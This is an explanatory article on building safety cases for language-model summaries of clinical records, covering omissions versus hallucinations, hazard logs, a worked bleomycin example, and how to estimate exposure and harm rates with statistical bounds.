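# Arguing that omissions by a language model are safe enough: low exposure and assured detection in safety cases

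## Safety cases, omissions and the choice between two arguments

Hospitals and other organisations have begun to use large language models to summarise long documents such as patient records and maintenance manuals. A summary can leave out something its reader needed to know. Where an omission could injure someone, the people who deploy the tool may have to show in advance that omissions are safe enough, and an established way to do this is to write a safety case. Its author can argue that the situations in which a missing fact matters are rare, or that a missing fact will not lead to harm, often because something will detect the omission first.

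### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, take much the same definition from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. They trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas and the railways followed after their own disasters. Regulators in these industries stopped prescribing methods and set goals instead, and developers and operators had to show how they had met them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI models and add that the argument should be defensible, so its author should expect it to be challenged.

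A safety case has three working parts. Suppose a language model summarises a maintenance manual and might drop a warning about a pressurised valve:

- **Claim:** a missing warning will not lead a technician to open the valve under pressure.
- **Argument:** an interlock holds the valve shut while the line is under pressure, so a technician who never saw the warning still cannot open it.
- **Evidence:** test records for the interlock.

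Without the middle line, the test records describe only a valve and have no bearing on what a technician has or hasn't read. The middle line is also the one to challenge, by asking whether every valve in the manual has an interlock and whether the interlock still works in a power cut.

Writing a safety case does not in itself make a system safe. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that they can become mere paperwork, as the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. They also concede that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. They expect the argument to be more detailed the more critical, novel and uncertain the system is, and a language model in a clinic is all three.

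### Hazard, severity, exposure and assurance

In a hypothetical hospital, a language model summarises each patient's record before surgery. The records are long and anaesthetists have little time, so they plan the anaesthetic from the summary. A few of the records contain a fact that should change the plan.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a real fact of that kind, past treatment with the chemotherapy drug bleomycin, to show how a patient could come to harm. The drug may leave the lungs sensitive indefinitely. High levels of oxygen, which anaesthetists routinely give, can then trigger fibrosis, a scarring of the lung tissue, even years after the chemotherapy. Mortality in the reported cases is high. The anaesthetist who advised on the work recalled that staff used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes. Today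 the warning is often one of many electronic flags.

A **hazard** is a state of the system or of its use that can lead to harm. Here it is an anaesthetist about to give high-concentration oxygen to a patient without knowing about the bleomycin. The missing line in the summary contributes to the hazard but is distinct from it, because the anaesthetist could still learn of the drug some other way. **Severity** is how bad the harm is if it happens, and this patient could die.

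**Exposure** is how often the system is in a situation where a given failure could lead to harm. In the invented hospital, that means how often a patient with a bleomycin history arrives for surgery under general anaesthetic. Exposure depends on which patients come to the clinic, not on how often the model fails, so it would be the same whether the model omitted every mention of bleomycin or none.

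**Assurance** is justified confidence that a claim in the safety case is true. A team that never gathered the evidence has no assurance, even if its tool happens to be safe.

### Omission and hallucination

An omission is information that the source contains and the task requires, but the output lacks. The definition refers to the task because a summary is meant to leave out most of its source. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had a model label 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions according to whether the clinician's own summary of the stay reflected them. The model found no counterpart in the summary for 63.5% of the sentences, and judged that the summary stated only 5.9% directly. These labels are rough, as the model agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled a sample. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language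 Models*, a study of patient discharge instructions, defines an omission more strictly, as absent information that is clinically salient and necessary for safe and effective care.

A safety case should also count the patient's whole record as the source, not only the text that the model received. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected doctors' comments on a tool whose model could handle only 8,192 tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word) at a time. One doctor complained that this limit had cut the summary down to two notes. Suppose a third note mentioned bleomycin. The summary would be complete if scored against only the text that the model received, but it would still omit a drug mentioned in the patient's record, and the risk to the patient is the same however one scores it.

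A hallucination is the opposite fault, a statement in the output that the source does not support. Kahl and colleagues report an example of each. In the hallucination, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe, but it appeared as moderate in the summary. A reader who doubted the word "moderate" could check it against the note. In the omission, one of the notes recorded that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, and the summary left this out. A reader could check every sentence of that summary against the record, find them all correct, and still not know about the transplant assessment.

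The two faults therefore need different checks. To look for hallucinations, a checker takes each statement in the summary and asks whether the source supports it, so the summary serves as the list of things to check. Lin and colleagues point out that no such list exists for omissions. The checker has to go through the record, decide which facts belong in a summary, and then see whether each one is there. Deciding which facts belong is a judgement about importance, on which competent people disagree.

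Experiments with automated checkers support this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation company Composo tested LLM judges, which are large language models that assess another model's output. They built pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how reliably each of eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. All eight ran on one family of models without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold in other setups. The gap persisted when the team re-ran two of the designs on a second family.

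Their explanation is that an omission "leaves no text to point at". *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether language models notice deleted text, offers some support for this, because models did substantially better when the testers marked each gap with a placeholder. Nobody can do that for a real summary, since it requires knowing where the gap is. The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), under the study's least favourable review conditions, models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught 71–86% of the wrong entries that the experimenters had added, but 10–15% of the correct entries that they had deleted. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) reports that a detector for faulty summaries of software bug reports also had more trouble with removals than with additions.

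It is less clear whether people have the same weakness. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they did not measure this. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients missed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the planted errors, with little difference between omissions and false statements. That is one study of a different task.

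The measured frequency of omissions depends a good deal on how they are counted. Kahl and colleagues found 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or errors in feedback on 147 summaries. The model that wrote the summaries dates from March 2023, and the doctors could only report the gaps they noticed. Across published audits of AI scribes, tools that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, omissions make up 54–86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes under a stricter standard of proof and found that omissions made up 23.1%. When they re-reviewed a sample of the same candidate errors under a lenient instruction, the share accepted as genuine rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that uses a published omission rate in its own safety case therefore needs to check what that audit counted.

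### The rule from York

The choice between the two arguments comes from the preprint with the bleomycin case. Three of its four authors work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the fourth at Bradford Royal Infirmary. They mainly ask whether LLM judges can replace human reviewers in safety-critical work. They observe that the tasks on which such judges reportedly perform well tend to be classification tasks, such as identifying patient conversations that raise a safety concern, and that these tasks carry no risk of omission. Where omission is a substantial risk, they think it is not enough to add a judge or to have the model consult a store of trusted documents before it writes. They note that one elaborate framework of this kind substantially reduced omissions but did not eliminate them.

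Clegg and colleagues write that a safety case can argue that exposure to the risk of omission is low. If exposure is high, the safety case should argue that an omission "will not contribute to known hazards", which, they write, "implies that a method for detecting the omission in LLM output can be assured".

The rule comes from a short passage in a preprint by Clegg and colleagues and is not a binding standard. A university repository still listed the work as a preprint in an entry last changed in May 2026. The rule also does not rest on an experiment. Clegg and colleagues built a demonstration, which included a scoring scheme for comparing risk briefs, but chose not to publish error rates from it. The rule is still worth having because it makes anyone writing a safety case say which of the two arguments they are making, and each has its own burden of proof.

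The authors call exposure high when an omission "could occur in many contexts", which describes breadth rather than frequency. A dangerous omission that is possible in dozens of kinds of operation has high exposure in this sense, but it may be rare if the hospital performs each of them once a year. An omission that is possible in only one kind of operation has low exposure, though it may be common if the hospital performs that operation every morning. Frequency is the better basis for a safety case because it can be combined with severity to give an amount of harm. Breadth still matters as a warning that the safety case's author may not have thought of every situation.

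The same preprint acknowledges that, as of December 2025, the only way to check for omissions was to review the output by hand against the source. The high-exposure route needs a detector (any method, automatic or human, that checks an output for omissions). By that account, anyone who took this route then needed a person to reread the record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Automated detectors have appeared since, including one from Lin and colleagues. Their performance has to be measured to determine whether any of them is good enough for a safety case to rely on.

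### What each argument obliges its author to prove

An author who argues from low exposure has to describe the dangerous situations before counting them. In the invented hospital, this means listing the facts that would change an anaesthetic plan. The author then has to show how often patients with those facts arrive, using evidence about that hospital's own patients. Tests of the model can't show this. Even if a tool kept nearly every important fact in a trial, that would be evidence about its failure rate, not about exposure.

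The author must also show that the frequency is acceptable given the severity, and that it will stay acceptable. If the hospital opens a cancer unit, the number of bleomycin patients goes up and the argument weakens, even though the software hasn't changed. Low exposure also does nothing to protect a patient who does arrive with a bleomycin history and whose summary omits it.

If exposure is high, the author has to identify the hazards and show why an omission would not contribute to any of them, in all the contexts where it could occur. The rule covers only "known" hazards, so a less thorough hazard analysis makes the claim easier to make but less valuable. If the reason is a detector, the author needs evidence of how many real omissions it flags in the setting where it will run, and evidence that a flag reaches someone who can act on it before the operation. Clegg and colleagues ask elsewhere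 in the preprint for errors to be both detected and handled, and a warning that nobody reads meets only the first requirement.

Evidence about a detector is hard to get because its failures, like the omissions it is meant to catch, produce no visible sign. When it raises no flag, either the summary is complete or the detector has missed something. A year without flags could therefore mean that the summariser is excellent or that the detector is useless.

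The rule allows an author to use different arguments for different omissions by the same tool. Suppose the invented hospital sees very few bleomycin patients and many who take blood thinners. Its safety case might rely on low exposure for bleomycin, if the severity allows it, and on detection for blood thinners. Each argument would need its own evidence, and good results from the detector on blood thinners would not make up for an unreliable count of bleomycin patients.

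## Define which omissions matter and trace them to harm

Whichever argument the invented hospital makes, it needs to know which omissions the argument covers. It can count **critical items**, which are pieces of information whose omission can contribute to a hazard. Past treatment with bleomycin is a critical item, but a childhood ear infection almost certainly isn't. The broader statement "the summary may leave things out" is true of every summary, and nobody can test it or use it to count omissions.

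### From decisions to critical items

It is better to build the list by starting from the decisions that people make with the summary and working back to the facts those decisions depend on. Going through some records and marking whatever looks important tends to work badly, because nearly everything in a patient record was once important to somebody. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post about systems that generate text, Reiter argues that what a text must include depends on its purpose and on what matters to its reader, and that unimportant content can make a text less useful.

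An anaesthetist who reads a pre-operative summary has to decide:

- whether the operation should go ahead that day
- which drugs the patient should stop, and when
- whether to use a general anaesthetic or a spinal injection
- how to keep the airway open and how much oxygen to give
- what to monitor, and whether the patient needs a critical care bed afterwards

For each decision, the team asks which facts in a record would change it. For the decision about oxygen, one such fact is whether the patient has had bleomycin. Blood thinners affect two decisions, which drugs to stop and whether a spinal injection is safe.

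The demonstration by Clegg and colleagues includes something close to such a list, in the form of "quality gates", which are rules about facts that a risk assessment must not miss. One gate is to delay the operation if the patient's potassium is 6.0 or above. Another, for patients with a stent (a small tube that holds a coronary artery open), requires the type of stent, the date it was placed, the reason for it, and every antiplatelet drug (a drug that stops clots forming) with its last dose. The date matters because, under this gate, the risk is high for the first 30 days after a bare-metal stent and the first three to six months after a drug-coated one.

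A summary that reads "previous coronary stent" would therefore pass a crude check but omit the date, which may determine whether the operation should go ahead. The list should state each item in as much detail as the decision needs, such as "stent, with type and date" rather than just "stent".

Clegg and colleagues kept their lists of gates short, partly because this made the output of their AI agents more consistent. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but a hospital shouldn't let it limit which omissions the safety case covers. If the clinicians name forty critical items and the software can handle only fifteen reliably, the other twenty-five are still critical, and the hospital has to explain in the safety case what protects patients if those items are omitted.

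### The omission guideword and the hazard log

Once the team has candidate items, it needs a systematic way to ask what happens when one is missing. One method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which safety engineers have used since the 1960s, first in the chemical industry. A group goes through a design one flow at a time and applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For a cooling pipe, "no" leads the group to ask what happens if no water arrives. SHARD, a variant for software, applies guidewords to flows of data, and one of them is "omission".

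Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, applies both methods to healthcare conversational agents, including one that handles insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy. The analysis treats failing to provide a dose and providing an incorrect dose as separate hazards. This makes sense because a patient might question a strange dose but might not realise that a dose was due.

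For a summary, the question becomes "what happens if the summary doesn't mention this?" The group needs people who know what goes on in an operating theatre and people who know how the software loses text. If the honest answer is "nothing", the item comes off the list. Otherwise the group records the answer in a **hazard log**, a running record of each hazard, its causes, its effects and the measures that control it. Here are three entries for the invented hospital:

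| Critical item | How the summary might lose it | Effect if nobody notices | Severity | Existing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past course of bleomycin | The only mention is in an old letter that never reached the model | High oxygen, then lung injury | Major | Clinic nurse, cancer team, anaesthetist |
| Current blood thinner | The model shortens a long list of medicines | Heavy bleeding, or bleeding around the spinal cord after a spinal injection | Major | Clinic nurse, anaesthetist |
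| Date of a coronary stent | The model keeps the diagnosis and drops the date | A clot in the stent if the patient stops antiplatelet drugs too early | Major | Cardiology letter, anaesthetist |

The severity labels follow the five-step scale in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The scale rates the death or permanent incapacity of one patient as "major" and of several patients as "catastrophic". The team should enter the worst plausible outcome, as Aftab does. Most patients who miss a dose come to no harm, so recording the typical outcome would leave out the serious harms that the log is meant to prevent.

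A full log also has a column for likelihood, which is easy to fill in wrongly. Asgari and colleagues base their likelihood bands on how often an error appears in the generated text, from under 1% of notes to over 90%. These bands describe how the model behaves, but how often a patient comes to harm also depends on exposure. The invented hospital therefore leaves the column blank until it has counted its patients.

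Wishful thinking is most likely in the "Existing checks" column. "The anaesthetist would notice" counts as a check only when somebody has specified what the anaesthetist looks at, when, and whether the missing fact appears there.

In England, two national standards require a hazard log for this kind of software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Neither party could complete the bleomycin row alone, because the supplier knows whether its model can read a scanned letter, but only the hospital knows whether a nurse still opens the record. Both standards were under national review in September 2026, when Flashman (2026) summarised his response in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, so a team that borrows an older template should check it against the versions in force.

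### One omission from the record to the operating theatre

A table entry leaves out some of the steps between a missing line and an injured patient. Suppose a man comes to the invented hospital to have a hernia repaired under general anaesthetic. Fifteen years ago another hospital treated him for testicular cancer. His record contains one letter about it, which says he had "three cycles of BEP", a common combination of three chemotherapy drugs. The B stands for bleomycin, but the word "bleomycin" appears nowhere in the record.

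The summary "previous testicular cancer, treated, in remission" is accurate but doesn't name the drug. Copying "BEP" from the letter would help only readers who knew what the initials meant, so the log should include a requirement that the summary name the drug.

In the pathway Clegg and colleagues describe, the surgeon refers the patient to a pre-assessment clinic. Staff there read the record, write a first assessment of the risks, and call in a consultant anaesthetist or another specialist if they find something unusual. This is a good opportunity to catch the bleomycin, because there is still time to look up an old letter. But the check depends on somebody reading the record. If the nurse reads the summary instead, the hospital has removed the check, even though the log still lists it.

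The cancer team might catch it next. Clegg and colleagues point to the oncologist's treatment summary, and to meetings where the oncologist, surgeon, anaesthetist and specialist nurses discuss a patient together. Bleomycin may well come up at these meetings when the patient is having cancer surgery, particularly if somebody already suspects lung trouble. But the team will probably never meet to discuss a man with a hernia who left cancer care a decade ago. The surgeon could also notice, but has little reason to look into old chemotherapy before repairing a hernia.

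That leaves the anaesthetist on the morning of surgery, whose assessment is usually the primary check. The anaesthetist sees "previous testicular cancer" and may ask about it. The patient may remember having chemotherapy but not the names of the drugs. If the anaesthetist doesn't pursue it, there is no later check, because the rescues that Clegg and colleagues think most likely all come before the day of surgery.

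In theatre, nothing looks wrong, so the patient gets the usual high oxygen before he falls asleep and during the operation. The harm may then appear as acute breathing difficulty, falling blood oxygen and a lasting loss of lung function. Staff would normally respond to the falling oxygen by giving more, which could make this patient worse.

Clegg and colleagues base their claim about oxygen and lung injury on a 2012 review of how chemotherapy affects anaesthesia. A hospital with a real entry in its log should ask its own anaesthetists how strong that evidence is today.

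Tracing the path to harm also changes the log's bleomycin row, which listed three checks. For this patient, the nurse may be reading the same incomplete summary as everyone else, and the cancer team is no longer involved. That leaves one check, which depends on a busy anaesthetist asking the right follow-up question.

### What studies find about frequency and severity

The hospital will also want to know how often summaries omit critical items. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England guidance requires an organisation that adopts an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but sets no standard for producing it. Published rates measure quite different things.

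The largest sentence-by-sentence review of AI-written notes is the one by Asgari and colleagues, who call their annotation platform CREOLA. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops such tools. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 primary care consultations, and in nearly all of them GPT-4 wrote the notes. Fifty doctors took part in the review. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. (This is a much lower bar than "major" on the severity scale in the same paper, where it means death or permanent incapacity.)

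They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and rated 44% of them major. They also found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) were missing from the notes, and rated 16.7% of these omissions major. The paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is right if you compare one hallucination with one omission. But the 44% and 16.7% are shares of different totals, and there were more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major hallucinations (84). About a third of the major omissions concerned past illnesses, medicines, and family or social history, the categories that would include bleomycin.

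The 3.45% is also an average over very different setups. One version of the prompt led to 61 major omissions in 25 notes, and a later version led to none. But finding none in 25 notes is still compatible with a true rate as high as one affected note in nine.

Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. At least one omission survived this process in 15.4% of notes. The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one case the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. The panel's importance ratings varied a lot by type of fact. It rated 52 of 53 findings about a missing diagnosis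 as highly important, but only 3 of 16 about missing advice on time off work.

The audit gives no usable figure for how severe omissions are in general. Of the 617 findings with a severity grade, 476 were "critical", but the process had filtered out many of the less important errors before anyone graded them.

Some of the most alarming figures come from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They took real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, changed details to protect the patients, and ended up with 100 cases. Language models and medical AI tools then wrote their own advice. Three physicians had rated each possible action in each case, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of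 the severe errors. (Reiter's post gives 23% and 76% for the same study, probably from an earlier version.)

An omission in that study is a recommendation that the model should have made but didn't, such as for an important test. A model could give dangerously incomplete advice even from a summary that kept every fact in the record. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scoring was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Their results are good evidence that omissions can be dangerous, but the invented hospital can't use them to estimate how often its summaries will lack a drug.

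*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for answers to mental health questions. The team put 2,075 constructed questions to the model Llama 3.3 and looked for missing guidance that a person could reasonably expect. Omissions occurred in 13.2% of answers overall, but in 36.2% of answers about crisis and suicidality, where hallucinations occurred in only 4.3%. Topic may not fully explain the higher omission rate, because when the team compared failures with otherwise similar questions, longer and more complex wording made a significant difference and topic did not. Even so, a reader who saw only the overall rate would miss the much higher rate on questions where an omission could be fatal.

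| Study | What counts as an omission | Measured per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | A clinically relevant statement in the consultation that the note lacks | Transcript sentence | 3.45% |
| Fox and colleagues | The same, if it survives attempts to refute it | Note | 15.4% with at least one |
| Wu and colleagues | An appropriate action that the advice lacks | Severe error | Over 80% are omissions |
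| Ni and colleagues | Expected guidance that the answer lacks | Answer | 13.2% |

Ranking these rates would be a mistake. The one that looks lowest in the table, 3.45%, works out at nearly four omissions per note, while Fox and colleagues found none in about 85% of notes. Both teams took consultations from the same public collection of mock appointments, so different patients are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The teams also tested different tools and used different rules for counting omissions. For instance, the panel in the scribe audit accepted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 possible omissions that the panel had rejected and found that it had rejected 10 for this reason. A doctor who reads only the medication section would still miss those facts.

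Omission rates can be closer to each other when they share a denominator. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes, not far from 15.4%. Fox and colleagues consider the two figures consistent but don't take this as proof that either is right.

For the bleomycin row, the hospital needs to know how often its tool leaves out bleomycin when the record contains it. None of these figures measures that, and an average over thousands of ordinary sentences is very weak evidence about one rare drug in an old letter. The hospital has to measure this rate on records that mention the drug, then combine it with exposure to estimate harm.

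### When importance depends on context

So far, each item on the list has been either critical or not. Clegg and colleagues argue that an error's severity depends on where it occurs, and that recognising a serious one may take more context than anyone can give the model. Even the hernia patient's past chemotherapy with bleomycin makes no difference to the plan if he has a local anaesthetic and breathes ordinary air.

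Omitting bleomycin is so dangerous that the possibility of a general anaesthetic is reason enough to include it in every summary. A rule that included it only when a general anaesthetic was planned could miss patients who end up having one, because the tool may write its summary before anyone has chosen the anaesthetic, and an operation that starts under local anaesthetic sometimes has to continue under general.

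That approach doesn't work for every fact, though. Under one of the gates in the demonstration, for example, an acute infection of the lower airways should delay a planned operation. The same infection would rarely stop an emergency operation, and three months later it may not matter. If the hospital tells the tool to include every fact that could matter in some situation, the summary approaches the length of the record. The bleomycin warning then becomes one line among a hundred, much like the electronic flags that replaced the sticker on the paper notes.

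Some critical items are statements that something is absent. "No known drug allergies" is useful to an anaesthetist, and a summary with no allergy line leaves the reader unsure whether the patient has none or the tool omitted them. Asgari and colleagues added instructions to the prompt to record important negative findings and always state whether the patient has drug allergies. In the comparison that included this change, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 in 25 notes, but other parts of the prompt changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from these instructions.

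A prepared list will also miss any omission that nobody thought of. The scribe audit gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Fox and colleagues ran eleven searches for specific kinds of error and a twelfth for anything else. The twelfth produced 196 of the 618 confirmed findings, almost a third. The share of omissions that a prepared list would miss could be quite different, because the 196 include errors of every kind and some probably duplicate what the specific searches found. Still, the eleven categories came from people who knew the published research well, and they left a good deal uncovered.

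One response is to write broader entries, such as "any past treatment that changes how the heart or lungs respond to an anaesthetic". This would cover an unlisted drug that works like bleomycin, but it is much harder to test. A tester can check the bleomycin entry by finding every record that mentions bleomycin or BEP and reading each summary, but the broad entry requires a medical judgement about every record. A sensible log has both kinds of entry, and the safety case should claim tested performance only for the specific ones.

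The list will also go out of date. Semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes and weight loss slow stomach emptying, which can leave food in the stomach that a patient could inhale under anaesthetic. A list written before these drugs became common would probably not include them, and a summariser could drop them from every record without failing any test. The invented hospital therefore needs a named person responsible for the log, and an easy way for anaesthetists to tell that person about a missing fact that should have been on the list.

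## Estimate exposure and the resulting rate of harm

The invented hospital left the likelihood column of its hazard log blank until it had counted its patients. To fill it in, the hospital has to estimate how many patients a year come to harm because a summary omitted a particular critical item. It can do this by multiplying five numbers:

**harms a year = summaries a year × share of records that contain the item × chance that the summary omits it × chance that existing checks miss the omission × chance of harm if they do**

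Exposure is the number of summaries a year multiplied by the share of records that contain the item.

### The invented hospital's figures

The hospital produces 100,000 summaries a year, one for each operation under general anaesthetic. One record in 1,000 shows past treatment with bleomycin, so 100 summaries a year ought to mention the drug. The tool omits it from 5% of them, or five a year. Staff fail to notice 20% of these omissions, so one patient a year goes into theatre without anyone knowing about the bleomycin. One in ten such patients comes to harm. This gives 0.1 harms a year, or about one every ten years.

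Blood thinners appear in 30% of records. With every other figure unchanged, the hospital has 1,500 omissions and 30 harms a year. The last column of the table gives the bleomycin figures if the tool spreads to fifty hospitals of the same size. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Bleomycin | Blood thinners | Bleomycin, fifty hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries a year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
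| Share of records with the item | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exposure (summaries that need the item) | 100 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Omissions, at 5% | 5 | 1,500 | 250 |
| Omissions that staff miss, at 20% | 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Harms a year, at 10% | 0.1 | 30 | 5 |

Whether 0.1 harms a year is acceptable depends on their severity, among other things. At that average rate, the hospital has about a 90% chance of getting through its first year without a bleomycin injury, and a 37% chance of getting through ten years without one. A first year without an injury is therefore very weak evidence that the estimate is right.

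Changing one figure at a time shows how much each affects the estimated rate of harm. The hernia patient's path to theatre suggested that the existing checks could be weaker than the log indicated. If staff caught none of the omissions, the bleomycin estimate would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 harms a year.

### Where the omission rate belongs

Exposure to omission depends on how many patients have each critical item, so keeping 95% of critical facts does not show that exposure is low. The tool keeps 95% of mentions of both bleomycin and blood thinners, but omitted mentions of blood thinners lead to 300 times as much harm, entirely because more patients have that item.

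The mistake also produces wrong totals. Suppose the hospital uses the 5% omission rate in place of the share of records, and multiplies 100,000 summaries by 5% to get 5,000 omissions. This assumes that every patient had bleomycin. With the same figures for staff and harm, the hospital would predict 100 harms a year, a thousand times too many.

The error can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the supplier improves the model until it omits blood thinners from only 1 in 1,000 of the summaries that need them, and the hospital records this as low exposure. The hospital still has 30,000 patients on blood thinners, so its exposure hasn't changed. The formula gives 30 omissions and 0.6 harms a year, down from 30 harms but still six times the figure for bleomycin. The improvement also lasts only as long as the model keeps performing that well, whereas low exposure limits the harm even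 when the model performs badly. If an update made the tool omit both items every time, the hospital would have 2 harms a year from bleomycin and 600 from blood thinners.

The omission rate has its own trap, because it has to come from records that contain the item. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, tested a tool that used the model GPT-4o to summarise records from other hospitals. Two specialists compared 50 of its summaries with ones that physician assistants had written. All 50 patients had had a mammogram, and the tool's account of it was complete in 92% of cases. Only 18 patients had had an MRI scan, and the account was complete for 44.4% of them, or 8 of the 18. Anyone who divided the ten incomplete accounts by all 50 charts would report a failure rate of 20%, when the rate among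 patients who had the scan was 56%. (An incomplete account may still have mentioned the scan, since "complete" here meant that it held the key information an oncologist would expect.)

The hospital should also measure the chance that staff miss an omission, using patients whose summaries omitted the item, because these patients' records may be the hardest to read. Suppose half of the 100 bleomycin patients have a clear, typed letter about their treatment and the other half have a faint scan of one. The tool omits the drug for 1% of the first group and 9% of the second. Staff who check the record overlook the drug 4% of the time in the first group and 36% of the time in the second.

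The averages are still 5% and 20%, so multiplying them gives one unnoticed omission a year. Calculating the two groups separately gives a total of 1.64, because the tool and the staff tend to fail on the same patients. The formula would give the right answer if the hospital used the staff's miss rate on actual omissions, which is 33%.

### More summaries, more harm

When fifty hospitals use the tool, the expected harm from omitted bleomycin histories rises to 5 cases a year, but each patient with such a history still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed this way.

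*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful responses from chatbots, multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, the broadest including gibberish, because the predicted number of incidents depends on what counts as one. A hospital likewise has to define harm before it compares its figures with another hospital's. If one counts a cancelled operation and the other counts only injuries, their totals will differ even with identical tools and patients.

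Each of the fifty hospitals can correctly report 0.1 harms a year, and most will see no injury for years. Only someone who adds the hospitals together will see the total of 5 harms a year. The supplier is best placed to do this, so its safety case should use the total volume across all its customers. This matters in practice because the summariser that Kahl and colleagues studied was part of a standard record system and was already spreading nationally.

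### Put an upper bound on a rare item

If the word "bleomycin" is searchable, the hospital can search a whole year of records and count the patients. With the invented figures, it would find about 100. But some critical items appear only in scanned letters that a person has to read, and the hospital may be able to afford only a sample. For a rare item, that sample may contain no cases.

The true share can be above zero even when a sample contains no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressing surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. They recommended the rule that if an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

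If a share p of all records contains the item, the chance that one record lacks it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent records all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is very close to 2.996/n, which rounds to the rule's 3/n.

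Finding no instance of the item in 3,000 records supports the claim that it appears in fewer than 1 record in 1,000. If the item were in 1 record in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain three cases on average, and the hospital would have only about a 5% chance of finding none.

The invented hospital, where the share is exactly 1 in 1,000, would nearly always find at least one case in a sample of 3,000. With one case, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 1,000 for a sample of that size. The hospital shouldn't discard the sample and draw another, because anyone who draws enough samples will eventually get one with no cases.

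Repeatedly checking the bound as new records arrive, and stopping when it looks good, creates a similar problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds that stay valid however often the tester checks them. They apply to the probability of meeting any type of failure that testing has not yet produced. The 3/n rule has a narrower scope here, since a bound for bleomycin does not cover critical facts missing from the hospital's list.

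Applying the rule directly to injuries would avoid the chain of factors but could take decades. In the invented hospital, the harm from omitted bleomycin works out at one injury per million summaries. To show that the rate is no higher than this by observing no injuries, the hospital would need 3 million summaries, or thirty years of operation.

Engineers met this limit long before language models. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of one per 1,000 to one per 10,000 hours. The most critical aircraft software needs a rate of one per billion hours, which they cite an estimate would take 114,155 years to test. Splitting the harm into steps lets the hospital measure events that are frequent enough to count, but each extra step adds another estimate that could be wrong.

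### What breaks the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that the records are independent, that they represent the patients the tool will serve, and that the search would have found the item if it was there. Any of these assumptions can fail without the result looking wrong.

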